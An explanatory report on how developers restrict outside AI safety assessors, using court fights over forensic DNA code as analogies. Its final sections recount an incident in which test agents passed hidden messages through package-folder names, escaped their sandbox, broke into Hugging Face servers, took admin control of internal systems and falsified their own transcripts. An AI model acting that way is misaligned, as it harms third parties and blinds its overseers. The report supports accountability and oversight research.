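# Access controls that keep safety researchers from inspecting the AI systems they assess

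## Who assesses frontier AI systems, and what are they allowed to see?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep most details of how the systems work private, so outsiders assessing their safety usually need the developer's permission to see more than the public product. In November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

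An access control is a technical, contractual or legal rule about who may see or use a system, and how. Developers have good reasons for such rules, since a leaked model or security document could help criminals as well as competitors. But the rules also restrict the researchers who check these systems for danger. If a developer wants specific evidence of a problem before it grants access, and researchers could get that evidence only with access, the check may never take place.

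### The parties

Assessors are people or organisations outside the developer, including auditors and evaluators, that examine its AI systems or safety practices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" for all such work. Assessments vary considerably in who pays for them, who chooses the questions and who controls the evidence at the end.

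The developer's internal safety staff are the first to assess a system, and they usually see the most of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that in early 2024 developers still did most of the testing of unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. Because the company pays its safety staff, sets their tasks and owns what they find, they have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal teams to narrow the scope of a test, or to sign off early, so that a product can ship on time.

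Contracted assessors work under an agreement with the developer, whether or not they are paid. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, which tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the result, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline payment. Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according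 to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the technology that a donor-funded nonprofit does not have.

The developer has more say than the assessor over the scope of an assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release, and it provides more than this when it agrees that a test requires it.

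The contracts restrict assessors most by controlling the evidence. In the sample clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, "Confidential Information" includes the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. The assessor either keeps the right to use its work for non-commercial research or gets that right back under a licence from OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI owns the results under some agreements. Either way, the assessor needs written approval before publishing. Anthropic had similar power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

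Independent researchers, many of them at universities, have no such agreement. They find their own funding, pick their own questions and keep their own data, but they get the least access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. Researchers limited to these sources struggle to learn under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

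Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded and can bring expertise that private assessors lack. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But public status alone does not guarantee much time for testing. The UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Government institutes can hold their own test results, but they too handle developers' confidential information.

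None of this guarantees that a company will act on a finding. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 reports from government institutes, academia and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies fixed some of these problems without announcing it.

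### What there is to see

A language model is a large mathematical function that turns text into more text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every request. Researchers study activations for signs of what the model represents internally, such as whether it represents a statement as false while its output presents that statement as true.

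A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. An assessor with several checkpoints can see when a behaviour appeared, and perhaps which stage of training produced it. The raw chain of thought is the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from users. OpenAI has given some assessors access to it because it can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, even when the final answer looks like a real failure. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Assessors use it to measure what a model can do, because the ordinary version may refuse to answer even when it has the knowledge.

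### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box.

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. An assessor with this access can check, for example, whether the model refuses a particular set of 500 requests for help with a cyberattack. The assessor cannot establish that the model has no backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The assessor also cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the system itself and shows how that system behaves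 in practice.

Black-box access covers more than the name suggests. Charnock and colleagues include access to checkpoints, helpful-only models and raw chains of thought, because the assessor still only types prompts and reads outputs. Two assessors can therefore both report black-box access even if one tested the public chatbot and the other tested a version without refusals and read its reasoning.

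Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as selected activations or output probabilities. The probabilities help with rare behaviour. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

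where every term is also conditional on the request. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who can only ask and read, and who asks 1,000 times, has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10 per cent, of ever seeing it. With the token probabilities, the assessor can calculate the chance of that answer directly, without waiting for it to turn up. So grey-box access can answer "how likely is this exact harmful reply?", with the catch that the assessor must think of the wording first. It generally cannot answer "what inside the model causes the behaviour?" An assessor who can see a few activations may notice a pattern that accompanies deceptive answers, but to test whether the pattern produces them, someone has to change it and watch what happens.

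White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and architecture (the design of the network). It lets an assessor alter internal states, compute which small changes to an input would do most to break the model's safeguards, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). Fine-tuning can reveal whether the model still has a dangerous skill that its safety training only taught it not to show. If a short round of fine-tuning brings the skill back, the model still had it. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an assessor cannot settle whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, which would make a good score meaningless.

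Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, logs, internal test results and staff. An assessor with this access can look for problems that the company's own tests found but its public report leaves out. But someone has to run the model to learn how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried.

Researchers define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs white-box access or a close substitute, while Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on the assessor's own data under grey-box access. A report that gives only the access label leaves out much of what the assessor could do.

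### Five ways to limit access

Access controls can limit what an assessor can see, what they can do with it, how much time they have, who can take part and what anyone may publish. A developer can be generous on one of these limits and strict on another.

The object of access might be the public model, an unreleased checkpoint, a training log or the company's internal messages. Operations are what the assessor may do with that object. For the same set of weights, one interface might return only text, while another might let the assessor run almost any analysis but not take a copy. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access. The object and the operation need separate treatment because an assessor can study the weights without possessing them.

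Assessors with too little time can be unable to use the access they have. A team with full access to a model's activations, for example, gains little if it has no time to build the tools to read them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun those that failed, so they rely on existing methods and tend to catch the obvious problems.

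A developer may approve or reject individual members of the assessor's team and restrict which of its own employees they can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. Assessors also restrict their own staff. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the tighter levels only some of its staff know what a developer has shared.

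The last stage, publication, determines how much of the assessor's knowledge reaches anyone else. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic in October 2026, much of which did not reach its readers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement, arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the assessor's judgement about evidence it cannot check, which makes the assessor's independence more important.

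### From finished models to training and internal use

For several years, outside assessors mostly sent questions to a finished or nearly finished model through an interface. Developers still commission that work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from July 2026, combines knowledge tests with multi-step laboratory and programming tasks and expert review. But a company may use a model internally long before release, or never release it, so a test just before launch may come too late or never happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company had suspended access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic,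 Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In September, developers began to announce embedded assessments, in which outsiders work within the developer's premises or internal systems. Anthropic began with Accenture and then gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded assessors should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

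## Why does demanding evidence before access defeat an inspection?

An assessor who wants to read the logs of OpenAI's internal tests has to convince the company that the logs matter, but the most convincing evidence for that may be in the logs.

A show-cause requirement requires anyone seeking access to give specific grounds for it first. Such rules are common and often sensible. Police need grounds for a search warrant, for instance, and can usually find them by talking to witnesses or watching a building. The rule stops working when there is a circularity problem, meaning that the grounds exist only in the material the person is asking to see, so nobody can find them without access.

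### The argument in steps

1. A developer lets an assessor inspect a system only if the assessor first presents specific evidence of a serious fault in it.
2. Some serious faults leave no such evidence outside the developer's own systems and records.
3. The assessor can reach those systems and records only by inspecting them.
4. Nobody who already has access passes the evidence to the assessor.
5. Therefore, if all of a system's serious faults are of this kind, the assessor never inspects the system and never finds them.

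Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The second is hard to deny altogether, because a backdoor, for example, may never be visible to people typing prompts. But the argument does not establish how many serious faults are hidden in this way. A show-cause requirement does little harm if nearly all serious faults leave traces in public and a lot if most do not, and a regulator who looks only after a complaint cannot tell which is the case.

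Demanding evidence before access can defeat an inspection even when nobody acts in bad faith. A developer willing to open everything once it sees real evidence of danger will give the assessor the same refusal as a developer with something to hide, if both apply this rule.

### Four forms of the problem

The steps above demand grounds for suspicion, and patent plaintiffs face a similar demand. Software Litigation Consulting's *Hiding in Plain Sight* explains that US court rules require plaintiffs to have a reasonable basis for a complaint before they file it. In a software case, the best basis would be a comparison between the patent and the rival's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. But plaintiffs get that code through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, which begins only after they file the complaint. The consultancy suggests taking apart the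 product the rival sells instead. AI assessors can do something similar with a public model, but not with one the company uses only internally.

A developer might ask the assessor to name exactly which documents or data it wants, rather than to show grounds for suspicion. But an assessor cannot name an internal test it has never heard of. US federal courts apply a similar rule when a criminal defendant wants documents from a third party. The defendant must show relevance, admissibility and specificity, partly to prevent a "fishing expedition". The Champion's *A Creative Approach for Obtaining Documentary Evidence From Third Parties* argues that courts have used this test to keep defendants from documents that were clearly material to their defence. A developer can also answer an assessor's precise request honestly and completely while leaving out a more worrying file next to the one requested.

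Some gatekeepers want a record of trusted work, which an assessor can build only by getting access. A new group has no earlier inspections to point to, so the established groups get the next one too, and they have reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Denying access can also keep a body of research from growing. In *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* (2024), the law professor told a US Senate committee that she and colleagues at Berkeley had tried to buy a research licence for TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA. Its vendor, Cybergenetics, replied that it did not provide research licences. Company representatives had testified in court for years that the program was subject to peer review, yet researchers with no stake in the outcome could not add to the published record that courts were relying on.

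In the remaining form, the assessor already has the evidence but may not disclose it. METR, for instance, could not have argued in public for a deeper look at Anthropic by citing the evidence the company had removed from its report. *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025) describes a more extreme case from policing. Stingrays are devices that trick nearby phones into revealing information, and US police forces kept them secret for over a decade while using the results in court. The sales contracts required police to withhold information about the technology even when a court ordered them to disclose it. Officers who already knew how the device worked needed permission to talk about it, not more inspection. The secrecy ended after a defendant representing himself spent years in prison researching the police department that had used one.

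### An example with invented numbers

The harm done by a show-cause requirement depends on how often faults are visible from outside. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault. Outside warning signs, such as a strange public answer or a user's complaint, appear in 10 per cent of the faulty systems and 2 per cent of the sound ones. An inspection finds 80 per cent of the faults and never mistakes a sound system for a faulty one.

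Warnings then appear in 5 faulty systems and 19 sound ones. If assessors inspect only after a warning, they inspect 24 systems and find 4 faults. If they inspect every system, they find 40.

| Rule | Inspections | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only after a warning | 24 | 4 | 46 |
| Also inspect a random 20% of the systems without a warning | about 219 | about 11 | about 39 |
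| Inspect everything | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

The warnings in this example are useful. Before any warning, the probability that a given system has a serious fault is 5 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after one:

P(fault | warning) = (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.005 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 21%

A fault is about four times as likely when there is a warning sign. But if the developer requires at least a 50 per cent chance of a fault before it opens a system, no inspection ever takes place, because the chance is never above 21 per cent. The warning sign is five times as common in faulty systems as in sound ones, and it would have to be 19 times as common for the chance to reach 50 per cent.

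The absence of a warning is much less informative:

P(fault | no warning) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.976 ≈ 4.6%

A clean outside record barely lowers the chance that a system is faulty. Clean records are so common that 45 of the 50 faulty systems have one.

A random sample finds some of these. Inspecting 20 per cent of the 976 systems that had no warning adds about 195 inspections and about 7 faults, for a total of about 219 inspections and 11 faults. The sample finds only one fault per 27 inspections, compared with one per 6 for the systems with warnings. But it also provides an estimate of how many faults the warnings miss, which inspecting only after warnings cannot do. Without that estimate, nobody in this imaginary world would know that the 5 per cent figure was right.

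A show-cause requirement can also reward developers for disclosing less. Suppose developers publish less about their systems, so that warnings become half as common among both faulty and sound systems. Assessors now carry out 12 inspections and find 2 faults. That is still one fault for every six inspections, so anyone judging the requirement by its success rate would see no change, even though assessors now find half as many faults.

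### When the argument fails

The results change a great deal if outsiders can see more. Suppose warnings appear in 60 per cent of faulty systems and only 2 per cent of sound ones. A warning then raises the probability of a fault to about 61 per cent, which satisfies even the 50 per cent rule, and 49 inspections find 24 faults. The second premise is false for those faults, so there is no closed loop for them.

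Some of this evidence is available without access. Anyone can test a public model, incidents come to light when systems fail in use, and employees sometimes report what they have seen. But public testing reveals little about a model that has never left the company, and incidents reveal faults only after the harm has started. A whistleblower can provide a counterexample to the fourth premise, but only by taking a personal risk, and only if they knew where to look.

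Several weak signs can also combine into stronger evidence. With the original numbers, two independent warnings about the same system would raise the probability of a fault to about 57 per cent. But fewer than one system in the 1,000 would have both warnings, so researchers who waited for a second one would rarely get it.

The other way out is to lower the bar for looking. The first premise treats the evidence needed to begin an inspection as if it had to be nearly as strong as the evidence needed to conclude that something is wrong. Doctors do not work this way: they order a scan on a much weaker suspicion than they would need for surgery. Let p be the probability of a serious fault, L the loss if nobody finds it in time, and C the full cost of inspecting. If an inspection finds 80 per cent of faults and the developer fixes what it finds, inspecting is worthwhile when

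0.8 × p × L > C

For a system with a warning, an inspection is worthwhile if the loss from a missed fault is more than about 6 times the cost of inspecting. For a system without one, the loss must be more than about 27 times the cost. Requiring a 50 per cent chance of a fault before granting access makes sense only if the loss is about two and a half times the cost, which is implausibly low for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

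The weak point in this calculation is C, which has to include the chance that the inspection itself leaks a trade secret or creates a security risk. For the weights of a frontier model, the resulting losses could far exceed the value of the assessors' time. A high threshold may therefore be reasonable for handing over a copy of the weights but not for letting someone read a test log in the company's office. The calculation also depends on the developer fixing what the assessor finds, which outsiders often cannot confirm.

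### The case for asking for grounds first

Supporters of a show-cause requirement can use the same numbers to argue that evidence is a good way to decide where reviewers go. If there are only enough skilled reviewers for 24 inspections, using all 24 on systems with warnings finds 4 faults, while choosing 24 systems at random finds about one.

This is a strong argument for using evidence to decide which inspections come first, but a weaker one for refusing an assessor who has the staff and wants to inspect. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, so examining each one's main systems would take far less work than examining 1,000.

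Open-ended searches are a more serious worry. An outsider with unrestricted access to a company's messages and no stated question can keep reading until they find something embarrassing, even if it has nothing to do with safety. Employees who expect this may stop writing their doubts down, which would make the record worse for everyone. A developer can prevent much of this by asking what the assessor wants to find out and how. The question "Which internal tests found that the model misled its testers, and what did the company do about them?" limits the search, and an assessor can propose it without knowing the answer. A developer can fairly ask how an assessor would use some material, but demanding to know what the assessor will find in it creates the loop.

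Proportionality is the principle that a more intrusive search needs stronger grounds. It fits well with granting access in steps, where a light inspection on slight grounds may justify a deeper one. But this works only if each level of access can produce the evidence needed for the next. If a fault is visible only in the weights, an assessor can pass through every earlier level and still have no evidence to justify inspecting them.

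Wexler's work on police secrecy suggests requiring more of the party that holds the secret. She accepts that some secrecy is justified, since criminals could evade methods they knew about. But "you can't question a secret you haven't been told", so she would have judges ask what safeguards the police had placed on the information before the dispute. If a court order can match those safeguards, the judge should normally order disclosure. A judge can apply this test without hearing the secret, and the defendant does not have to guess what it is. For an AI company, the equivalent question would be how widely it already shares the material among its staff and contractors, and on what terms.

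### Defendants who asked for source code they had never seen

American criminal courts have dealt with the circularity problem in disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyzes samples containing several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. Its developer, Cybergenetics, treats the roughly 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret.

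In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. One laboratory had found that his DNA profile matched a sample from the victim, and that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have that profile. Cybergenetics later used its TrueAllele program to report a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer, who said that DNA was the only evidence against him, asked for the source code so that she could question how the program had reached that figure. The trial judge ordered disclosure and was prepared to protect the code's confidentiality. When the prosecution still refused, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

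In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed the order to disclose the code. It borrowed a test from civil litigation that required the defendant to make a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to his defence. The court thought it made no sense to order disclosure of a trade secret without such a showing, even under a protective order. Chubbs already had the program's manuals, patent documents and published articles, and Cybergenetics had offered to run further tests on some data of the defence's choosing. His DNA expert had declared that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the result, but had not explained how he would use it.

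That last criticism was reasonable, but the court also faulted the defence for not saying what the code could reveal that would help Chubbs. On this point it weighed a declaration from Mark Perlin, the program's creator, that reading the code would yield nothing meaningful against the views of people who could not know because they had never seen it. According to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists another California refusal, which an appeal court upheld in 2019.

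Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 article in the Stanford Law Review, argued that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because trade secret law protects companies from competitors and a defendant is not a competitor. She would let judges use protective orders to limit who sees the code and what they do with it, but would not let the owner withhold it altogether. According to Pamela Samuelson's review of the article in Jotwell, California created the first such privilege for criminal cases in 1991 to keep secrets from becoming public during trials, and *Chubbs* was the first appeal ruling to use it against a defendant's request. Supporters of the privilege reply that companies will invest less in forensic software if they cannot keep it secret. Wexler answers that protective orders preserve the software's commercial value, and that more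 openness might encourage innovation.

Her proposal would remove only the extra hurdle for trade secrets. The ordinary limits on discovery and subpoenas would remain, so defendants would not get everything they asked for. She also had some evidence that companies could accept this change. After she posted a draft in 2017, the developer in the Chubbs case began offering defence experts limited access under protective orders, according to the article's conclusion, which Boing Boing (2018) reprinted.

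Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, also asked for the TrueAllele code. His lawyers wanted it for a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program's methods. Cybergenetics offered to let one expert look at the code under supervision and on video, with a pen and paper for notes and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Perlin himself estimated that reading the whole program at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The company later dropped some conditions, but the two sides could not agree on terms, and the trial judge refused Pickett's request.

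The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) overturned that refusal. The court kept a show-cause requirement, which it called "particularized need", and listed four things for judges to consider: whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case. It found that Pickett had met the requirement and ordered the trial judge to compel disclosure of the code and its development records under a protective order.

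Pickett managed this without seeing any of TrueAllele's code. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what he would examine, how he would test it and why the company's conditions would hinder him. The California court had found no such explanation in Chubbs's case. The year before Pickett's case, the New Jersey court had overturned an order to disclose a ballistics program's algorithms because the record contained nothing concrete to support it.

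Pickett could also point to what happened when courts ordered disclosure of similar programs. New York City's medical examiner had developed one called FST and for years claimed a trade secret privilege over it. Wexler told the Senate that when a court ordered disclosure, a defence expert found an undisclosed function that discarded data from some calculations without alerting the user. The developers had added it after a regulator approved the program. By the time New York stopped using FST, thousands of prosecutions had relied on it.

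The New Jersey judges accepted that errors in comparable programs were reason enough to examine TrueAllele, without inferring that it had the same fault. They also let Pickett ask for categories, such as all records of crashes and bugs in the company's validation studies, without naming each file. Both decisions make the demand for evidence less circular, because the defendant can rely on evidence about a class of systems and describe the kind of record he needs.

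The evidence about other programs varied in quality. The court cited coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before anyone read the code. STRmix therefore supports the view that black-box tests can catch serious errors, and FST is the better example of an error they missed. STRmix's developers also responded that some claims about their software in the case's briefs were wrong (STRmix, 2021). Likelihood ratios are unusually hard to test from outside because they have no independently known true value, whereas an examiner can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample.

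Cybergenetics had 36 validation studies in its favour, and eighteen courts had refused independent review of its code. The New Jersey Appellate Division found neither persuasive. Only seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. The earlier rulings had relied largely on his testimony, on the studies and on one another, and the court called the result a "house of cards". None of the earlier courts had considered whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Thirteen days after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). In 2024, members of Congress introduced for the third time a bill to give defence teams source code, as Biometric Update's *Lawmakers try again for US bill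 that opens forensic black boxes* reported.

An AI assessor is in a weaker position than Pickett was. A judge can exclude a program's results if the prosecution will not disclose the code, but a developer that refuses an assessor access can usually keep using its model. Pickett's success also depended on someone else gaining access to FST first and on a federal judge unsealing its code. The protective order his own lawyers proposed would have allowed the TrueAllele material to be used only in his defence. If Adams had found a serious error under those terms, the next defendant's lawyers might not have been able to cite it.

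## What were outside investigators shown in two cases from 2026?

In two cases from 2026, AI developers let outsiders study unreleased models or internal records without a court order like the one Corey Pickett needed to see TrueAllele's code. METR reviewed four companies in February and March, and the reviews didn't depend on any company being under suspicion. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI invited three researchers to work out what the models had done.

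### METR's review of four companies

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR assessed whether companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by running commands and using other software.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR tested the models, added results from public models and from a separate search for weaknesses at Anthropic, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote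 the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and METR made small corrections, but no company could block the report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credited the depth of its access for a conclusion that did not need the caveats of its earlier projects. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the review also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies. Nobody outside the companies was in a position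 to complain about these incidents.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have left without announcement at any point before approving its disclosures, so one with an alarming private report could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers were not told when some supporting details had been removed.

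METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learned about the state of the industry but not which of the four had the weakest safeguards, which a regulator or customer would most want to know.

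### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without direct internet access. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network.

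ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. On 8 July an agent with one of these impossible tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents in the names of Artifactory folders. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

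Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when its staff found stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed this week-long delay among the main findings. Hugging Face published its own forensic analysis, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026).

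OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents in training had started leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests two days later. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

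### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call the three researchers' investigation the only external one. The security company CrowdStrike also examined the incident, but as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers.

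The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI also chose the start date, 26 June, because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and the end date, 13 July, because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then.

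Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment, but that OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. They could ask for data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

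The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. It had already announced, in an update to its first disclosure, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model (OpenAI, 2026). This was a sensible precaution for a model that had just broken out of its test environment, but it limited the investigators to reading what the model had written and done in July. They could not run new tests, such as giving it a solvable task to see whether it still joined the attack.

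### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts, which are records of everything an agent wrote and did, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the board's full 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, but the full set arrived late on the last day. In the first draft of their report, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

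On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, explaining that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for two more days. On this second visit they began tracing randomly chosen board messages to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then offered a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts, picked by a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced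 them.

Every message on the message board had an author, so the investigators could prove that transcripts were missing without having to name the missing files or know what they contained.

The investigators discovered only after they had the extra material that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run a different command. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published answer about concealment would have been incomplete, and neither the investigators nor their readers would have known how much was missing.

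### What seven questions could and could not reveal

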